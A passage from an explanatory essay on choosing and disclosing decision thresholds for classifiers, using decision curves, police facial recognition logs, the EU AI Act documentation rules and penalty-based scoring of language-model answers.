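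If the usual practice is to act on every case, the result may be easier to understand as work saved. Suppose guards now check all 10,000 images. Switching to A would spare them 89 needless checks per 100 images, but A would miss ten people in total. A reader with a t of 0.02 counts each miss as 49 checks, so the misses offset about 5 of the 89 spared checks. For this reader, switching to A is as good as sparing the guards 84 needless checks per 100 images without missing anyone.

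The formula predates its medical use. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who proposed it in 1884 while discussing Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts. It is a better basis than accuracy for answering Finley's critic. Finley gave 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms. By the formula, his forecasts beat a permanent "no tornado" for anyone who thinks a missed tornado is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which presumably included almost everyone living in a tornado's path.

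Net benefit also exposes poor calibration, which the ROC curve can't show. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The patients stay in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change, but a man with a 40 percent risk is now told it is 4 percent and may refuse a biopsy. Real models have milder forms of this problem. *Decision curve analysis* cites a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one that ranked patients better was also somewhat miscalibrated. According to Vickers and colleagues, the same research found that using a model that underestimated the risk was worse than giving every man at elevated risk a biopsy.

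Researchers sometimes see that a model does best at thresholds between 30 and 40 percent and conclude that patients should be treated when their risk is above 30 to 40 percent. Vickers and colleagues call this a fundamental misunderstanding. People have to decide which values of the threshold t are reasonable by thinking about the harms, before looking at the chart.

Deciding which values of t to plot is therefore another value judgment. In their prostate example, Vickers and colleagues stop at 20 percent because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses values from 5 to 20 percent and explains both limits. The lower limit is above the usual rate of bleeding after a tonsil operation, a choice that makes sense only if surgeons are right not to give every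 patient extra monitoring. The upper limit is based on an argument about harm, since it is below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. Because the study states both reasons, a surgeon who disagrees can at least see what to object to.

### What existing documents disclose

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each model. The card would describe what the model is for, how well it works for different groups, which decision thresholds it uses and why the developers chose them. These items cover much of the list above. But the example card for a smile detector reported all its error rates at a threshold of 0.5, so readers could not see how another threshold would have changed them.

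The longer system cards that companies now publish with language models explain some choices well. The card for Fable 5.1, for example, gives Anthropic's reasons for widening its cybersecurity safety margin. To know how far the weighting moved, readers would need the rates of misses and false alarms before and after the change.

The EU AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems include technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* reproduces the list of required contents, which includes "the main classification choices", what the system is designed to optimise for, and its accuracy for specific groups. The list doesn't mention thresholds or cost ratios, but providers must also describe "decisions about any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions they adopted to meet the Act's requirements. Accuracy is one of those requirements, so a choice between misses and false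 alarms should count as such a trade-off. However, a provider could read the phrase as covering only conflicts between requirements, such as accuracy and security.

Providers must also explain why their performance metrics are appropriate for the system, and this requirement may turn out to be more useful. A provider that tuned its threshold for the best F1 score would have to justify using a measure that gives misses less weight as the classifier improves.

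The public won't see most of this documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, it is meant to give national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that assess products) what they need to check compliance. The article gives people wrongly flagged by the system no right to read it.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires less detail, but its records are public. Central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record covers how staff use the tool, who reviews its output and how people can appeal. It also has a field for the model's performance, but departments choose which measures to report, so they could include errors at several thresholds but don't have to. Local police forces don't have to publish these records.

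Some police forces do publish logs of their live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police lists the threshold, the size of the watchlist, the estimated number of faces seen, the true and false alerts, and the number of arrests. On the day in Cricklewood, one of the six alerts was false. The log reports a false alert rate of 0.028 percent, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who walked past the cameras. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 17 percent. Both figures are correct, like the two ways of reporting Finley's false alarms, and readers can calculate either one because the log includes the counts.

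Counts also help readers catch mistakes. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) gives a false alert rate of 0.039 for a day with one false alert among 26,983 faces. The correct rate is 0.0037 percent, so the published figure seems to be about ten times too high. The register has nearly the same columns as the London log but leaves out the threshold.

Neither log has a column for misses. When a wanted person walks past and the software doesn't react, nobody knows there is a miss to record. Police can measure misses only by staging them, for instance by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. Without such tests, a force could raise its threshold until the software almost never reacted, and its log would show only a very low false alert rate.

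The London log also has no column for ethnicity. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the force's cameras wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, eight of them Black. Ten people are too few to measure a difference between groups precisely, but readers could not have learned from the log that most of them were Black.

The log for the Welsh port of Holyhead, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), counts alerts separately from interventions, so readers can tell whether officers acted on a false alert or ignored it. The log isn't easy to interpret, however, because two entries from February 2026 record an intervention and an arrest or other disposal, but no alerts.

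| Document | Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Reason for the choice | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, as proposed in 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| EU technical documentation | Not by name | Depends on the metrics | Depends on the metrics | Trade-off decisions | Authorities and assessors |
| UK transparency record | Not by name | If the department chooses | If the department chooses | Not by name | Anyone |
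| Metropolitan Police log | Yes | No | Yes | No | Anyone |

Readers can fill some of the gaps in the London log from other sources. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost false alerts for Wales police falling over time* summarises a laboratory test of the NEC software, which South Wales Police also uses at a threshold of 0.64. False matches increased at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and the test found no statistically significant bias at 0.6 or above. This may be why the forces use 0.64, but the log doesn't include a reason. For the national database, by contrast, the laboratory published error rates for many thresholds, but the authorities won't disclose which one the police use.

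### Telling a language model the penalty

Developers can also tell the system how errors are weighted. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks and argues that it encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence.

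The proposed remedy adds a confidence target to each question, such as "Answer only if you are > t confident", and states the matching penalty for mistakes. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. Answering then gains points on average only if the model's chance of being right is above t.

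The average score on such a test equals net benefit, with correct answers as true positives and mistakes as false positives. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines the rest. If it gives the same answers at every target, it scores 40 points at a target of 0.5, 0 at 0.75 and −120 at 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty on real harms but consider this impractical because the harms differ between uses and users. They accept that the targets may be "somewhat arbitrary or even random". Stating a target therefore makes the weighting visible but does not justify it. It does let people with different weightings use the same model, much as different readers can use the same decision curve.

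Stating a target also doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the scoring rule, in which a target of 0.85 means the model gains 0.15 for a correct answer and loses 0.85 for a mistake. It points out that such a rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows its chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. All four declined more questions as the target rose, but not enough of them. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

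The same study shows how a stated penalty for errors can change which methods developers adopt. The researchers had each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, because the model declined some questions it would have guessed correctly. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the same method raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

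Smaller models may hardly react to the target they are given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions it declined from 20 to 91 percent. With that line, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly fewer questions at the stricter target, when they should have declined more. Larger models can do better. In the emergency-care study, GPT and DeepSeek models followed the cost ratios in their prompts.

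Moon also tried applying the target outside the model, by converting each model's confidence in its answer into a calibrated probability and passing the answer on only if that probability exceeded the target. The system then answered 46 percent of questions at a target of 0.5, 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. But when Moon calibrated the system on one set of questions and used it on a harder set, it did worse at 0.75 than a model that never answered.

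A company that publishes the instruction "answer only if you are 75 percent confident" discloses the confidence target it set, but users also need to know how the model behaves in practice. Moon recommends reporting how often a model declines, whether its decisions change with the stated target, and which questions it answers.

### Objections to disclosure

The risk of publishing information about a system's errors depends on which details are released. A bank that announces which payments it doesn't check helps thieves, and an attacker who knows what a language model's filters miss can concentrate on that. However, someone on a police watchlist gains almost nothing from knowing that the facial recognition threshold is 0.64, because people can't see their own score as they walk past the camera. An attacker who can send a chatbot thousands of requests can find many of its weaknesses without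 any documentation. Overall error rates and the relative weight given to each type of error are usually safe to publish, but a list of successful attacks is not. Where even the threshold is sensitive, an independent body can see the full results and publish a summary. These risks justify keeping some details secret, but they don't justify hiding who made the decision or how often the system flags innocent people.

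Another complaint is that a cost ratio of 45 looks like a measurement when it is closer to an opinion. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that the gains and losses are impossible to measure in most applications. Even the error counts are uncertain. The ratio of 45 rests on only 20 extra people found at A, and chance could easily have made that number 11 or 29, which would put the ratio at about 80 or 30.

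These are good reasons to publish ranges and to round the numbers. They don't justify publishing nothing, because the operators still have to pick A or B, and their choice implies a ratio even if nobody publishes it. Decision curves are useful here because they don't require an exact ratio. A reader who only knows that a miss is between 100 and 500 times as bad as a false alarm can see from the curves that A is better than B.

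Vickers and colleagues have a different reason for not worrying much about statistical uncertainty. They argue that someone in a hurry should take a bus route that averages 30 minutes over one that averages 35, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This is right for a person who has to leave now and loses nothing by choosing either bus. An organisation that could collect more data before it starts flagging people should care more about the uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues agree that confidence intervals can help show whether more research is needed.

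In a 2018 article on trust in science, the philosopher Stephen John raised the more troubling objection that openness can make people distrust experts who deserve their trust. Many people have an idealised picture of how science works. If openness shows them that good scientists don't match this picture, they may conclude that the scientists are bad rather than that the picture is wrong. A hospital might similarly lose patients' trust by announcing that it accepts one missed heart attack for every few hundred people it spares from needless tests, even if that balance is excellent and every other hospital strikes the same one.

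John is probably right that this sometimes happens. But his argument assumes that the experts deserve trust, and outsiders who examine a threshold are often trying to find out whether they do. The police chiefs knew for more than a year that their software was biased, and their silence preserved more trust than the facts justified. The hospital could reduce the problem by showing its error rates beside those of the alternatives, including having no system at all. Patients who see that every option misses some heart attacks have less reason to think their hospital is uniquely careless.

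Some systems, such as Uber's test car, have no single threshold to publish. Even one sentence in a prompt can act as a setting. Moon trained a model to decline questions it was unlikely to get right. At a target of 0.75, the model answered about 1 percent of them. When Moon added a request to the prompt to keep the reply to a few words, the model answered more than 90 percent.

For systems like these, organisations should report errors for the whole system as people use it, and measure them again after any change. They can add counts for each stage. A school district could list how many alerts the software raised, how many the reviewers cancelled and how many reached the police. Such a list would have shown that the false alert at Kenwood reached the police despite being cancelled, which figures for the software alone could not show.

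### A disclosure for the camera system

Suppose a mountain rescue team uses the invented camera system to look for lost walkers and has chosen threshold A. The team's disclosure could fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 10,000 images from the team's own cameras, 100 of them showing a person (base rate 1%) |
| Definition of "person" | At least one of three labellers saw a person |
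| Threshold A (in use) | 90 people found, 10 missed, 990 false alarms |
| Threshold B (rejected) | 70 people found, 30 missed, 99 false alarms |
| Share of alerts that are false | 92% at A, 59% at B |
| Implied cost ratio | A missed person is at least 45 times as bad as a false alarm (30 to 80, allowing for chance) |
| Best option at other ratios | Above 891, check every image; from 45 to 891, A; from 1.4 to 45, B; below 1.4, no system |
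| After an alert | A volunteer looks at the image for about two minutes, and searchers go out only if the volunteer sees a person |
| Who chose | The team leader, with the volunteers who check the images |
| Why | 20 more people found for about 30 extra hours of checking |
| Not tested | Fog and snow |

A biologist who thinks a missed hiker is only ten times as bad as a false alarm can see from the same page that B would suit the survey better. Another rescue team would need to check the base rate in its own images before copying the threshold. If only one in 1,000 shows a person, choosing A over B implies that a miss is at least 450 times as bad as a false alarm.
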